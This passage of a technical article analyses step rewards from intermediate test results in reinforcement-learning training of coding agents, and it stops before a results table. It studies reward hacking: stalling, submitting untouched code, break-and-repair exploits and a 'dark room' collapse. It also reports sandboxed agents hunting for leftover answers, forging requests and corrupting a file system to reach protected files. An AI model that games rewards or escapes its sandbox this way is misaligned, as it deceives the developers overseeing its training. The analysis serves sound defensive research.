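The training algorithm can recover the information by crediting each step with its own reward, or with the rewards of only the next few steps. Then the edit that broke five tests gets −0.05. But the algorithm no longer maximises the return of the whole rollout, and the theorem applies to that return. For example, an agent that has to break tests halfway through a restructuring would get a penalty for a necessary step.

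Hu and colleagues chose to keep the terminal potential. Their untouched workspace has Φ = 0, so the reward for a rollout is

R = success + λΦ(final)

where success is 1 or 0 and λ is a weight, which they set to 0.25. They state openly that this changes the objective, and that setting the terminal potential to zero would bring back the silent groups. Their measurements show how much is at stake. They graded 192 rollouts, in 24 groups of eight, on a task that involves building a data warehouse. Every rollout got an outcome reward of 0, so the outcome reward gave none of the 24 groups any signal. The final potential varied within every group, with rollouts ending at levels from 0.05 up to 1.

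The same choice, applied to the pass fraction with λ = 0.25, gives the four failed rollouts in the made-up group leave-one-out advantages of +0.07, +0.03, 0 and −0.10. The group now provides a signal, but policy invariance no longer holds. A developer who compares whole rollouts can't have both, because any reward that separates two failed rollouts has to score one kind of failure higher than another.

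### How much success the agent may trade away

Part of the original ranking still holds. A rollout that passes earns 1 + λ and one that fails earns at most λ, so a failed rollout can't outscore a successful one. If some policy solves the task every time, it is still the best policy.

Language models choose their actions at random, however, and on hard tasks they mostly fail. What training increases is the average reward, and here the kept potential can reverse a preference. Suppose a policy passes with probability p and its failed rollouts end with an average potential of f. Its expected reward is

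p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)λf

Hu and colleagues compare two policies with success rates p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is the lower. The worst case is that the first policy's failures end almost complete and the second policy's failures end with nothing done. Even then, the first policy can win only if

p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁)/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is never more than λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.2 at λ = 0.25.

A reversal can happen outside the worst case, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures average Φ = 0.9, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures average Φ = 0.2. The first policy's expected reward is 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3275, and the second's is 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.29. Training would favour the first policy, although it solves half as many tasks.

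The bound tightens as the success rate rises. A policy that passes 80% of the time can beat another only if the gap is below 0.04. So the distortion matters most on tasks the model rarely solves, which are also the tasks where shaping can help most.

The bound also assumes that Φ lies between 0 and 1. Cui and colleagues' verification potential can fall to −0.6, so failures can differ by more. If it entered the reward in the same way with their weight of 0.2, the same algebra would give a maximum gap of 0.24 instead of 0.17.

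Hu and colleagues answer that any distortion would show up in their results because they report only strict pass rates. But a distortion smaller than the benefits of shaping could go unnoticed, since the pass rate would still improve overall, and they didn't try other values of λ.

### When leaving the code alone pays better

When the pass fraction is the potential, a policy that does nothing gains the most from keeping the terminal potential instead of setting it to zero. This follows from the same formula, although none of the papers discussed here derives it.

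Suppose the untouched code scores 0.98, a failed attempt leaves it at 0.5 on average, and an attempt succeeds with probability p. Submitting the untouched code earns 0.98λ. Attempting a fix earns p(1 + λ) + (1 − p) × 0.5λ. The attempt is worth more only if

p > 0.48λ/(1 + 0.5λ)

At λ = 0.25, that is 0.12/1.125, or about 11%. Below that success rate, training favours submitting the original code, even though this never solves the task. The outcome reward alone would favour trying at any success rate above zero.

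| Weight λ | Largest gap in success rate that a worse policy can overcome | Success rate above which editing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 32% |

The threshold depends heavily on how much a failed attempt lowers the pass fraction. If failures leave it at 0.9 on average, editing is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 2% at λ = 0.25. If failures don't lower it at all, any chance of success is enough. The figure of 0.5 suits an agent that often leaves a broken import, but is too pessimistic for a careful one.

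Subtracting the starting pass fraction gives untouched code a score of 0 and the failed attempt a score of −0.48, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. The potential used by Hu and colleagues avoids the problem because their untouched workspace scores 0 and no workspace can score lower, so an attempt can't score worse than doing nothing. In a repository where most tests already pass, the pass fraction starts near its maximum, and most edits can only lower it.

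A smaller λ lowers the threshold but weakens the signal from failed groups. Cui and colleagues' verification potential also lowers the threshold somewhat. Their formula gives −0.35 to an attempt that fixes nothing and breaks half of the pass-to-pass tests. With a weight of 0.2 and the terminal potential kept, editing would have a higher expected reward than not editing when the chance of success is above 5.5%, compared with 8.7% for the pass fraction at the same weight.

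### Rollouts that run out of budget

Many rollouts end because the agent runs out of steps or tokens, as weaker models usually do on long tasks. Hu and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, filled its 65,536-token context before submitting in 52% of its rollouts.

Under the theorem, a rollout that runs out of budget ends like any other. Grześ makes this point for rollouts with a fixed number of steps, where the state at the cut-off is terminal and needs a potential of zero. Müller and Kudenko explain that shaping normally subtracts the current potential in the next transition, but a rollout that stops has no next transition. The same code can therefore have a potential of 0.98 in a rollout that continues and 0 in one that ends there.

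If the training program resets the potential to zero only when the agent submits, the agent can avoid losing potential by never submitting. Suppose λ = 0.25 and the agent's code has Φ = 0.98. If the agent submits, it loses 0.245 of potential and gains 1 if the code is correct. If it runs harmless commands until the budget runs out, it loses nothing, so stalling is better unless the code has at least a 24.5% chance of being correct. If the program instead resets the potential when the budget runs out but not on submission, the agent will submit unfinished work early to avoid the loss.

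Hu and colleagues keep the potential in both cases, so an incomplete workspace earns λΦ(final) whether or not the agent submits it, and stalling has no advantage over submitting. Finished work can earn the outcome reward only if the agent submits it. In one group of eight rollouts, five ran out of context, two submitted an incomplete warehouse, and one built the complete warehouse but never submitted it. That last rollout earned 0.25, and would have earned 1.25 if it had taken one more action to submit.

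Under this treatment, a rollout that never submits still gets a positive reward, and in a failed group it may well get the highest advantage. The model then learns from a rollout that made good progress but used up its whole budget. The outcome reward corrects this only once some rollouts in the group submit working solutions.

### When the potential becomes the whole objective

When every rollout in a group fails, they all receive the same outcome reward. If the terminal potential stays in the reward, Φ alone determines which rollouts the update reinforces, so the usefulness of the update depends on what Φ measures.

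*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, describes bug-fixing runs whose shaping terms gave points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a diff. The terms eliminated the all-zero groups, but the model responded with more edits, test runs and diffs, none of which fixed the bugs. The theorem did not cover these terms because they were not differences in a potential. However, a potential that measured activity would have pushed training in much the same direction on failed groups.

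*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives a more controlled warning, based on experiments with the 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter Qwen3 models. The main tests were in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. At each step, the agent predicted features of what it would see next, such as its location. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent received a reward of 0.1 times the change in that score. Over a rollout, these rewards could add up to at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task.

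Every run that kept this reward under standard GRPO normalisation collapsed in ALFWorld. The agent ended up predicting its observations perfectly but completing no tasks, because it had settled into behaviour that was easy to predict, which Wang compares to sitting in a dark room.

The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a failed group, the rewards differ only by λ times the differences in the shaping score. Their standard deviation is also proportional to λ, so λ cancels:

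advantage = λ(score − mean score)/(λ × standard deviation of scores)

A shaping reward of 0.01 therefore produces as large an update as one of 0.1. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate ended at 1% or below each time. Removing only the division by the standard deviation, at the original weight of 0.1, raised the success rate from 1.0% to 51.6%. A run with the same change but no prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the shaping had not helped. Keeping the division but dropping the failed groups gave 39.6%. Once a model had collapsed, removing the division no longer helped.

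The theorem's guarantee does not hold here, for two reasons. First, Wang's potential scores the agent's own predictions, so it depends on the policy as well as the state of the environment. Second, the training code normalised each step's reward against the rewards of all the other steps in the group, up to 200 of them, and did not use the small total over a rollout. Because the guarantee concerns total returns, this normalisation would void it even for a potential that met all the theorem's conditions.

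The evidence is limited because most variants ran with a single random seed, the models were small, and none of the tasks involved a code repository. A random potential with similar variation, which the agent couldn't control, reduced success to 23.4% without causing a complete collapse. So amplification alone lowers success, but the complete collapses came from a score that the agent could raise without doing the task.

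Using the pass fraction can reward an agent for leaving the code untouched, which is a version of the dark room problem. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail. Seven attempted a fix and ended with a pass fraction of 0.5, while one submitted the untouched code at 0.98. For any weight λ above zero, GRPO gives the untouched code an advantage of +2.65, as much as a lone success among eight rollouts can get, and gives each attempted fix −0.38. Without division by the group's standard deviation, and with λ = 0.25, the leave-one-out advantages are +0.12 for the untouched code and −0.02 for each attempted fix. The +0.12 is about an eighth of what a lone success would get.

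Hu and colleagues cite Wang's result and argue that their reward is safe only because their Φ measures exact progress towards a known correct state. They also subtract the group mean at each turn, and their description of that step includes no division by the standard deviation, so λ keeps its effect. A developer using the pass fraction can adopt the same normalisation by changing one line of code. Measuring exact progress is much harder, because nearly all the tests in an ordinary suite pass before any work is done.

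## Running the tests after each change to the code

To reward each step by the change in Φ, the training program has to run the required tests on unfinished code during a rollout. Each such run is a probe. The agent must not see the tests or their results, because it could then write code that handles only the cases they check. Probes also have to take little compute, since a rollout may contain dozens of edits.

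### Testing a copy of the code

The simplest method would be to put the hidden tests into the agent's sandbox, run them and let the agent continue. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared two ways of grading agents that work through a series of requests in one repository. The first was to grade each request inside the agent's own container, which left the tests for finished requests in the repository. The second was to copy the agent's files before adding any hidden tests, grade the copy and throw it away. The leftover tests raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points, although they covered only earlier requests.

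Deleting the tests after each probe may not be enough to hide them from the agent. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that runs DeepSeek's training sandboxes. Agents in those sandboxes searched log files for leftover answers and tried to forge requests to the program that executes their commands. After the developers restricted access to the log files, one agent tried to reach protected contents by swapping the data of two files at the file-system level, which corrupted the file system and forced a shutdown. The tests and their results are therefore safer in a separate sandbox that the agent's commands can't reach.

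### Shadow probing

Cui and colleagues give every rollout two sandboxes that start out identical. The agent works in the primary sandbox, and the training program runs the tests in the other, which they call the shadow:

1. The program computes a hash of the repository before and after each action. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the files change.
2. If the hash is unchanged, the step keeps the previous test results. If it has changed, the program puts the action in a queue, together with the repository state that the action should produce.
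3. The shadow sandbox replays the queued actions in their original order and runs the required tests after each one.
4. When the agent finishes, the program waits for any remaining probes, computes Φ for each state and works out the step rewards.

The hash also detects edits made through shell commands, which a list of editing tools would miss. The agent keeps working while the tests run, which is harmless because training doesn't use the rewards until the rollout is over.

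Cui and colleagues logged 9,600 bug-fixing rollouts, in which the program made 38,330 probes, or about four per rollout. Only one turn in twelve changed the repository. A probe took 1.79 seconds to replay the action and 7.31 seconds to run the tests. The agent spent an average of about 79 seconds generating text and running commands between edits, so most probes had plenty of time to finish. The wait at the end of each rollout averaged 2.07 seconds.

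The saving is modest for tasks like these. Waiting for the tests after every edit would have added about 29 seconds to each rollout, which took roughly 376 seconds for generation and command execution.

The second sandbox also needs processor time and has to be set up. Cui and colleagues run both sandboxes on the training machines, whose CPUs are often idle while the GPUs generate text. They use a system from Yuan, Wu and colleagues' *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which isolates tasks with Linux's own file-system controls instead of containers. In their tests, preparing an environment took about 24 seconds, compared with 90 with containers. With containers, setting up the second sandbox would take longer than running all four of its probes.

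### When one probe takes five minutes

Probing is much more expensive when the agent writes a whole repository, because it makes more edits and the test suites are slower:

| | Fixing a bug | Writing a repository |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 9,600 | 2,814 |
| Probes | 38,330 | 74,673 |
| Probes per rollout | 4.0 | 26.5 |
| Test time per probe | 7.31 s | 308.77 s |
| Test time per rollout | 29 s | 2.3 hours |

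The agent's work took 29 minutes per rollout and the tests took 2.3 hours, so stopping the agent for every probe would have made rollouts more than five times as long. Cui and colleagues used four shadow sandboxes for each rollout. Each sandbox replays the edits up to a different point and tests that state, and the program then puts the results back in order. Even if the tests were divided perfectly, four sandboxes would need 34 minutes to run them. The probes were complete in only 35% of rollouts when the agent finished. The program let the rest run while other rollouts in the batch continued, and by the end of the batch the probes were complete in 96% of rollouts. It waited for the remaining probes before updating the model.

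They also merged probes. If consecutive edits change exactly the same set of files, the shadow replays all of them but runs the tests only after the last. Each edit in the group then gets an equal share of the change in Φ. This saved 2.94 probes per rollout, about a tenth of the total, or 15 minutes of testing.

Running fewer tests per probe might save more. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system for speeding up code, uses records of which tests execute which lines to select the tests that an edit could affect. It ran 47% to 99% fewer tests than the full suites contain. A probe could select tests the same way and reuse the old results for the rest, which would keep the denominator of the pass fraction unchanged. But the time saved could be proportionally smaller if most edits affect the slow tests.

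### What happens when the program skips a state

Skipping a test run doesn't change the total shaping reward, because the program keeps using the last measured share of passing tests, Φ, until the next run, and the intermediate values still cancel. This also works with a discount factor below 1, as long as the program tests the final state.

The rewards for individual edits do change. In the earlier example with 100 tests, the first edit fixed one test, the second broke five, and the third repaired those five and fixed another. Three ways of measuring the same rollout give these rewards:

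| Probes | First edit | Second edit | Third edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every edit | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Second and third edits merged | +0.01 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.02 |
| Only after the third edit | 0 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

With merging, the edit that broke five tests earns a small reward. The program can't detect a regression that the agent repairs between two test runs, so it can't penalise the edit that caused the regression or reward the repair.

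When an agent renames a function in one file, every test that uses the old name fails until the agent updates the other files. Running the tests only after those updates avoids penalising the agent for unfinished work, but it is hard to tell unfinished work from a mistake.

If the program caps the reward for each step, as Cui and colleagues do for whole repositories, the total reward can depend on how often it runs the tests. Three edits that each make three more tests pass earn 0.3 apiece, or 0.9 together, when the program tests after each one. If it tests only after the third edit, it counts just three of the nine newly passing tests and gives 0.3. However, merging edits before testing can stop an agent from gaining reward by breaking ten tests at once and repairing them slowly. If all those edits change the same file and the program merges them, the net change and the reward are both zero.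 An agent could get around this by changing a second file along the way.

### Probing only when the agent runs its own tests

Whenever the agent runs a recognised test command, such as pytest or `make test`, Xu and colleagues' program saves a patch containing the difference between the current code and the original. It saves the patch whether the agent's tests pass or fail, and ignores their output when computing the reward. The evaluator later applies the patch and runs the hidden tests on the resulting code. The idea is that an agent probably runs tests when its edits are complete enough that the code might work, so half-finished edits are less likely to lower its reward.

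This produced an average of 2.35 extra patches per rollout, compared with about four probes when Cui and colleagues tested after every change. The models and tasks differed, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how many probes were saved. Saving a probe or two would matter if each took five minutes, but it hardly matters when each takes a few seconds.

The weakness is that the agent influences when the program measures its work. The instructions tell the agent to write and run a script that reproduces the bug, but the program doesn't recognise a plain Python script as a test command, so an agent that relies on such a script gets no intermediate measurements.

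Training could also teach the agent to avoid testing broken code. Xu and colleagues give steps less credit if they lead to a low-scoring snapshot, so an agent can escape the penalty by repairing its code before running a test. That would be a bad habit, since tests are most useful when the code is broken.

Over 210 batches of 512 rollouts, Xu and colleagues recorded 1,047 intermediate segments that ended with a change in the hidden test results, about one per hundred rollouts. A model trained with the same scoring rule but no credit for intermediate states produced 5,741. They also found fewer and smaller drops in the pass rate between snapshots, which they interpret as fewer regressions. But a model that had learned to test later would produce the same pattern. Running the hidden tests after every edit by both models would distinguish the two explanations. Neither group trained one model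 under both testing schedules, so it's unclear which schedule produces the better agent.

### When replay produces different code

Shadow probing is accurate only if the replayed actions produce the same repository as the original actions. Cui and colleagues argue that they usually do, because a software-engineering agent mostly changes files inside a controlled sandbox. They don't report how often the two repositories matched.

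Their method has an obvious gap because the shadow replays only actions that change the repository. Suppose the agent installs a package outside the repository and then adds an import for it. The installation doesn't change the hash, so it never enters the queue. The import works in the primary sandbox but fails in the shadow, so a correct edit can get the penalty for breaking every test that loads the file. This could happen in the whole-repository tasks, where the agent may install third-party packages. Xu and colleagues reduce the risk by installing the dependencies beforehand and switching off the network.

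Changing directories can cause the same problem. If the agent enters a folder with one command and edits a file there with the next, replaying only the edit may fail or change a different file. *HerAgent* (2026), a system for setting up software environments, reruns every finished setup in a clean container for this reason. The paper lists changed directories, temporary environment variables and cached packages among the things that can make a setup work only once.

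*TenonAgent* (2026), which shuts down idle sandboxes and rebuilds them later, sets stricter conditions. Every action must run as a fresh process, and later actions can't depend on an open shell session or a server running in the background. All files needed after a rebuild must be in designated directories. If a task breaks these rules, the system keeps the original sandbox running.

Some commands give different results when rerun, for example if they write the current time, use random numbers or download a file that has since changed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) measured this in a simulated tool-use benchmark where tools failed at random. The researchers restored 24 saved states with identical hashes and continued each one with a fixed sequence of decisions. At a 20% failure rate, 20 of the 24 restored runs differed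 from the original run because the snapshot had not recorded the random number generator's position. Saving that position removed every difference.

Five restored copies of each state agreed with one another even when they differed from the original, so comparing shadow sandboxes with each other would not reveal this kind of error. They have to be compared with the primary sandbox. Every rollout already allows one such comparison, because the final grading and the last probe should test the same code. If their results differ, either the replay went wrong or [the tests are unreliable](#).

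### Saving the state instead of replaying it

A saved patch avoids some of these problems because it records file contents instead of the commands that produced them. Applying the patch therefore restores a random number or timestamp exactly as the agent's command wrote it. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) uses patches to restart agents partway through earlier attempts, and replays the full list of actions only if the agent appears to have changed something outside the repository, such as an installed package.

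*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran stored patches from an earlier experiment whose grader had removed edits to test files before scoring. Applying the patches unfiltered would have tested different code, so the researchers rebuilt the filter and checked the size and checksum of all 6,006 patches.

A patch also leaves out everything beyond the repository. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) includes a task whose final check needs a database stored elsewhere on the machine. New agents that started from a saved patch solved it in none of five attempts, while agents that started from a snapshot of the whole sandbox solved it in four of five. On another task, where the useful work was all in files, a patch was enough in all four attempts. Most bug fixes probably resemble the second task.

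Snapshots are becoming fast enough to take after every edit. *DeltaBox* (2026) lists 10 to 100 milliseconds for saving the file system alone and 0.2 to 2 seconds for saving a whole virtual machine, including its running programs. Replaying an action took Cui and colleagues 1.79 seconds on average. *Planarian* (2026) takes snapshots between an agent's commands while the model is generating its next action, which, like shadow probing, can avoid adding delay. The tests would still take as long to run, so for whole repositories faster snapshots would barely reduce the total time.

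## Feeding the step rewards into training, and what the runs found

A step reward affects training only after the algorithm converts it into an advantage for the tokens the model wrote at that step. This is simple when there is only one step. *Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used score differences this way as early as May 2025 to train a model to improve patches without running any code. The model reads an issue, the relevant files and several earlier patches, then writes a new patch. Its reward is the new patch's score minus an earlier patch's score, less a penalty for bad formatting. The scores come from a second model trained to tell correct patches from incorrect ones, so the potential is a learned judgement rather than a test result.

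The earlier patches come from previous versions of the model, so the model can't inflate its improvement by starting badly, as it could in the two-answer set-up of Cho and colleagues. But because the earlier score is fixed before the model writes anything, the patch with the largest improvement is also the patch with the highest score, and subtracting the earlier score doesn't change what the model learns to prefer. The trained 32-billion-parameter model solved 35.8% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch per issue, and 41.6% when a scoring model and unit tests picked the best of 50. These results support training on a learned score, but they give little evidence about whether training on score differences helps.

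A software-engineering agent takes dozens of steps, so its developers have to decide how much of each reward to credit to the step that earned it and how much to the earlier steps that led up to it.

### From test results to an advantage

Cui and colleagues set each step's reward to 0.2 times the change in the verification potential (the one with separate shares for fixes and regressions) plus 0.05 times the change in a navigation potential, which measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found. The list of relevant files comes from the human-written fix or the dataset's annotations. A file counts 0.2 once its path appears in search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The count never falls, so rereading a file earns nothing.

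Each step then gets a share of the rewards that follow it, which they call backward credit:

credit = own reward + 0.2 × (0.9 × next reward + 0.81 × the one after + …)

A malformed tool call incurs a further penalty of 0.25. Backward credit is meant to reward preparation, because an agent that reads the right file usually sees no change in the test results until it edits the code some turns later.

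In the example with 100 tests, the three edits had rewards of +0.1, −0.025 and +0.125. Suppose they come twelve turns apart, which was about the average spacing in the logged run. The turn just before the third edit gets 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.125 ≈ 0.023 of backward credit, and the turn ten turns before that edit gets 0.009. The second edit, which broke five tests, gets 0.007 of credit from the later repair, which raises its total to −0.018.

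The last stage adds this credit to the rollout's leave-one-out outcome advantage, which is the same for every step. With 16 rollouts per task, the outcome advantage depends on how many of them succeed:

| Successes among 16 rollouts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.07 |
| 8 | +0.53 | −0.53 |
| 15 | +0.07 | −1.00 |

The step credit is small compared with most of these numbers. Fixing one of two fail-to-pass tests adds 0.1, which outweighs the −0.07 that a failed rollout gets when its group has one success. With two successes, each failure gets −0.13, so even the correct fix has a negative advantage. So in most failed rollouts, training still discourages good edits, though less than it discourages the other steps.

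### What the theorem still covers

Only the first stage of this update, the difference in potential, meets the conditions of the invariance theorem. It meets them because both potentials depend only on the repository and on what the agent has already seen, and because neither the difference nor the return is discounted.

Cui and colleagues don't subtract the final potential at the end of a rollout, although the theorem requires it. But adding that subtraction without changing anything else would do harm. When 15 of 16 rollouts succeed, submitting a correct solution would get +0.07 from the outcome and −0.2 from the lost verification potential, so training would discourage the agent from submitting.

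Most of a step's credit comes from its own reward. The formula is equivalent to adding 80% of that reward to 20% of the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, discounted at 0.9. The theorem doesn't cover credit weighted this way, which can penalise an agent for breaking tests partway through a restructuring. If the agent breaks all 98 pass-to-pass tests and repairs them ten turns later, the step that broke them loses 0.12 and gets back less than 0.01. In a group with 15 successes, that step's advantage is about −0.04, even though it was necessary and the rollout succeeded.

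The discount of 0.9 also departs from the theorem, because it applies to plain differences. The penalty for malformed tool calls isn't a difference in any potential either, though it seems unlikely to change which code the agent prefers.

Adding the credit after the group comparison rather than before it is relatively harmless. No group average is subtracted from the credit, so if all 16 rollouts make the same fix, each fix gets +0.1. Subtracting an average that doesn't depend on the action would make the updates less noisy, but it wouldn't change their direction over many rollouts.

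### The cap on whole-repository rewards

For agents that write whole repositories, Cui and colleagues drop the navigation potential and count at most three gained or six lost tests per step. The net reward from the break-and-repair cycle described earlier grows with the size of the break. Breaking twelve tests in one step counts as six lost, and repairing them three at a time counts as twelve gained, for a net gain of six tests, or 0.6 after the weight of 0.1. This follows from the formula, but Cui and colleagues do not report an agent doing it.

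Whether training would teach an agent this cycle depends on the credit rule. The step that breaks the tests gets −0.6. If the four repairs follow immediately, backward credit adds 0.2 × 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66) = 0.19, which leaves −0.41. Even an endless series of gains could add only 0.54. The breaking step's process credit is therefore always negative, and the agent seems unlikely to learn the cycle from it. If the algorithm instead credited each step with the undiscounted sum of all later rewards, the breaking step would get −0.6 + 1.2 = +0.6, and training would reinforce it. The short horizon that voids the theorem's guarantee therefore also blocks this exploit.

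It doesn't block a milder distortion. One edit that makes twelve tests pass earns 0.3, while four edits that each make three pass earn 1.2 between them, so the agent does better by working in small pieces. (That may be a good habit anyway.)

Gains and losses still wouldn't cancel if the caps were equal. With both at six, breaking twelve tests at once would lose six units, while repairing them in two steps of six would earn twelve. A developer who wants to limit large jumps could compress the potential, for example by using the square root of the number of passing tests. Going from 0 to 200 passing tests would then earn about 14 units instead of 200, and gains and losses would cancel exactly, but each additional test would earn less than the one before.

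### Results on bug fixing

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 1,952 Python bug-fixing tasks. They then averaged four attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro:

| Training | Verified, % solved | Pro, % solved | Turns per attempt on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 30.8 | 80 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 58.2 | 33.9 | 114 |
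| Leave-one-out, outcome reward | 59.4 | 34.7 | 116 |
| With the navigation potential | 60.7 | 35.8 | 96 |
| With the verification potential | 62.0 | 38.0 | 87 |
| With both potentials | 63.8 | 39.3 | 82 |

Compared with the leave-one-out run without potentials, the step rewards raised the score by 4.4 points on Verified and 4.6 on Pro. The gap between 63.8% and GRPO's 58.2% overstates their effect, because those two runs also use different outcome advantages. Most of the gain comes from the verification potential, which is based on the tests. Adding it raises the Verified score by 2.6 points without the navigation potential and by 3.1 with it, and the Pro score by 3.3 and 3.5 respectively. The similarity of these four gains is probably the best evidence in the table that the verification potential helps.

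Backward credit also seems to help. Removing it from the full method gave scores of 61.4% on Verified and 38.3% on Pro, and attempts on Verified took 94 turns instead of 82.

The paper gives one score per setting and no error bars. Xu and colleagues evaluated on the same 500 Verified tasks with eight attempts each, and their 95% intervals for such differences were about ±1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. By that standard, the 3.1-point difference for the verification potential is probably real, but the 1.1 points that the full method lost with GRPO's advantage could easily be noise.

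Cui and colleagues also evaluated the model every five training steps and reported the best checkpoint's score, which inflates every trained model's result relative to the untrained model's. If checkpoint scores varied around a common level with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten would be about 1.5 points above that level. Comparisons between trained models are less affected because each had the same advantage.

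### Where the gain came from

Their program filters out groups with uniform results, so the step rewards never trained the bug-fixing model on a group without a success. Partial credit could help most in those groups, but it could also do the most damage there, as in Wang's collapsed runs. The four-point gain came from dividing credit differently within groups that already had a signal, so the experiment doesn't show what the same potential would do in groups without one.

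The full method also kept rollouts shorter, at 82 turns, while training on the outcome alone lengthened them from 80 turns to about 115. Backward credit is one possible explanation, since a turn close to a fix earns more than a turn long before it. But the runs also differed in how they rewarded rollouts that hit their turn or context limit with passing code. The full method multiplies the outcome reward by the share of turns the agent had used when it first reached the solution, so an agent that solves the task at turn 50 and carries on to turn 200 gets 0.25. In the outcome-only run, it gets a flat 0.6. Under the full method's rule alone, the agent would learn to stop sooner, and no run separates this effect from that of the potentials.

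Cui and colleagues also built their own versions of four competing methods. G-RA rewards well-formed tool calls and preferred tools, but only if the rollout's final result is good enough. It scored 57.9% on Verified, no better than the outcome reward, so adding rewards during the rollout doesn't automatically help. SWE-TRACE, in which a language model grades rollouts against a checklist for each task, was the closest competitor at 60.5%.

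The other two, GiGPO and GraphGPO, are more informative comparisons because they had access to the same intermediate test results. GiGPO compares what happened after different rollouts reached the same state. GraphGPO joins all the rollouts into a map of states and credits a step for moving closer to a successful state. For both, Cui and colleagues defined a state by how many tests of each kind pass and which relevant files the agent has found. GiGPO scored 58.4% and GraphGPO scored 59.9%. So how the test results are used seems to matter about as much as having them, although researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

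Raising the weight of either potential first improved the scores on both benchmarks and then lowered them, and too much weight on the tests lowered them more than too much on the files. Cui and colleagues suggest that strong step rewards suppress exploration. Another possible explanation is that a large weight on the tests comes close to rewarding partial fixes regardless of the result. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.2, fixing one of two tests would add 0.5, which almost cancels the advantage of −0.53 that a failed rollout gets in an evenly split group. The sweep used the same benchmarks as the final comparison, so if it guided the choice of weights, the comparison slightly favours the method.

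### Results on whole repositories

For whole repositories, Cui and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on the tasks from Zhao and colleagues. They tested it on Doc2Repo, with 50 tasks, and NL2Repo-Bench, with 104:

| Training | Doc2Repo | NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 25.7 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 51.3 | 28.0 |
| GraphGPO | 52.4 | 30.1 |
| SWE-TRACE | 51.9 | 30.9 |
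| Step rewards from test counts | 54.7 | 33.1 |

The gains over GRPO are 3.4 and 5.1 points. The 3.4-point gain is less than two of 50 tasks, so the 5.1-point gain on NL2Repo-Bench is stronger evidence. There are no ablations here, and part of the gain may again come from the leave-one-out advantage. But the navigation potential is switched off, so the step rewards consist almost entirely of test results.

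The filter is also looser. It removes a group if all rollouts pass the same number of tests, or if nearly all tests pass or nearly all fail in every rollout. A group can stay in the update even if no rollout solves the task completely, as long as the test counts differ. If the outcome reward is 0 or 1, as in the general formula, every outcome advantage in such a group is 0, and the model learns from the step credit alone. The bug-fixing runs avoided this situation. Training didn't collapse, which is mildly reassuring, although an agent that starts with an almost empty repository can't score well by leaving it alone.

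### Comparing a snapshot with other rollouts' final scores

Xu and colleagues assign credit without using the change from the previous state. Their method, snapshot slicing, cuts a rollout into slices. A slice ends where the agent ran its own tests and the hidden test results had changed since the last cut. Every token in the slice then gets the same advantage:

advantage = score at the end of the slice − average final score of the other rollouts

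In effect, the method treats each snapshot as if the agent had submitted it. The score is a weighted share of passing tests. The last slice gets the ordinary leave-one-out advantage, and so does a rollout with only one slice.

In the NumPy task, the other seven rollouts had an average final score of 6/7. The agent's first edit passed every test, so its slice gets 1 − 6/7 = +0.143. The rewrite that broke five tests scored 1/3, so its slice gets −0.524. Without slicing, both would have received −0.524. In the aiohttp task, the average was again 6/7. The edit with the missing import scored 0 because it failed every test that carried weight, so its slice gets −0.857, and the repair gets +0.143. Without slicing, both would have received +0.143.

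This correction is much stronger than Cui and colleagues' correction. Suppose the missing import broke two of the 65 pass-to-pass tests and left the fail-to-pass test failing. Their rule would penalize that edit by 0.023 and leave it with an advantage of +0.12, before any backward credit. If the repair came within six turns, backward credit would more than cancel the penalty, because the repair also completes the solution. That isn't unreasonable, since the faulty edit contained the version check that the final solution kept. Snapshot slicing instead gives −0.857 to the whole slice, including the version check and all the reading that led up to it.

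Comparing a slice with finished work can penalize real progress. If an agent has fixed one of two problems and the other rollouts usually fix both, the slice gets a negative advantage even though it improved the code. Xu and colleagues counted how often slicing changed the sign of an intermediate slice's advantage. In 23.4% of cases it turned a zero or negative advantage positive, and in 23.9% it turned a positive one negative. They describe the second group as regressions that lost undeserved credit. Some could equally be unfinished repairs on the way to a correct solution, and the counts don't distinguish the two.

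The rule has no policy invariance either. An ordinary policy-gradient method credits an action only with later rewards, because the action can't have caused earlier ones. Here, a slice's advantage depends instead on the state of the code when the slice ends, so it includes what earlier slices achieved and excludes what happens later. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their objective as a surrogate for final success.

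### Does slicing help?

To measure the effect of slicing, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 on 4,455 tasks with and without it, using the same scoring rule for final patches. They repeated the comparison with the harmonic mean of the two pass rates as the score. The table shows how often one attempt succeeds:

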